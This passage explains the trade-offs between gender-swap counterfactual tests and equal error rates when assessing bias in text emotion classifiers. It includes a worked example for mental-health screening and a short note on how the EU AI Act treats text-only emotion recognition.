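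Testing for equal treatment isolates a cause. If changing only "he" to "she" moves a support message down the queue, the pronoun is responsible, and that is hard to defend to the customer. Comparing error rates can't establish this, because men's and women's texts differ in many other ways. The test also needs no information about the writers. But a model can pass while being equally wrong about both versions. Some swaps also change the meaning. Garg and colleagues note that "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so they concentrated on non-toxic comments, where equal outputs are easier to justify.

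Equal error rates matter because a classifier's errors affect the people who use the service. If the classifier misses a man's distress, it doesn't help him that the classifier ignores pronouns. But measuring error rates by gender requires trustworthy labels and knowing each writer's gender, and a developer could equalise the rates in bad ways, such as making the model worse for women or giving men a lower threshold. With thresholds of 0.50 for women and 0.42 for men, the same post with a score of 0.45 would lead to a call from a counsellor if a man wrote it but not if a woman did.

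Equal error rates also don't guarantee that other measures are equal. Suppose 20% of women's posts and 10% of men's are sad, and that for both genders the model misses 30% of the sad posts and wrongly labels 5% of the others as sad. It then labels 18% of women's posts and 11.5% of men's as sad. That difference would count as bias under the even split that Herbert and colleagues use as their baseline. The sadness labels are also correct 78% of the time for women but 61% for men. As Chen and colleagues note, earlier work proved that a classifier generally can't satisfy several such standards at once when the groups' true rates differ.

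Equal treatment and equal error rates are compatible. A classifier that recognised every emotion correctly would have equal error rates, and it would have no swap gap wherever the gender words don't change the emotion. Better evidence about understated writing, such as more self-labeled posts by men, could reduce errors on men's posts without giving gender words any role. Until then, the swap gap should be the test of whether the repair worked, since that is the fault it was meant to fix, and the error rates should be the test of whether the classifier is fit for a particular use. For mental-health screening, a large difference between men and women in missed distress is reason enough not to deploy the classifier, even with a swap gap of zero. Lowering the threshold for everyone may be the best short-term remedy, if the counsellors can handle the extra false alarms.

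### Text-only classifiers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so its rules on these systems don't cover a classifier that uses only the content of written text. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education covers inferring emotions from the way a person types, but not from written text.
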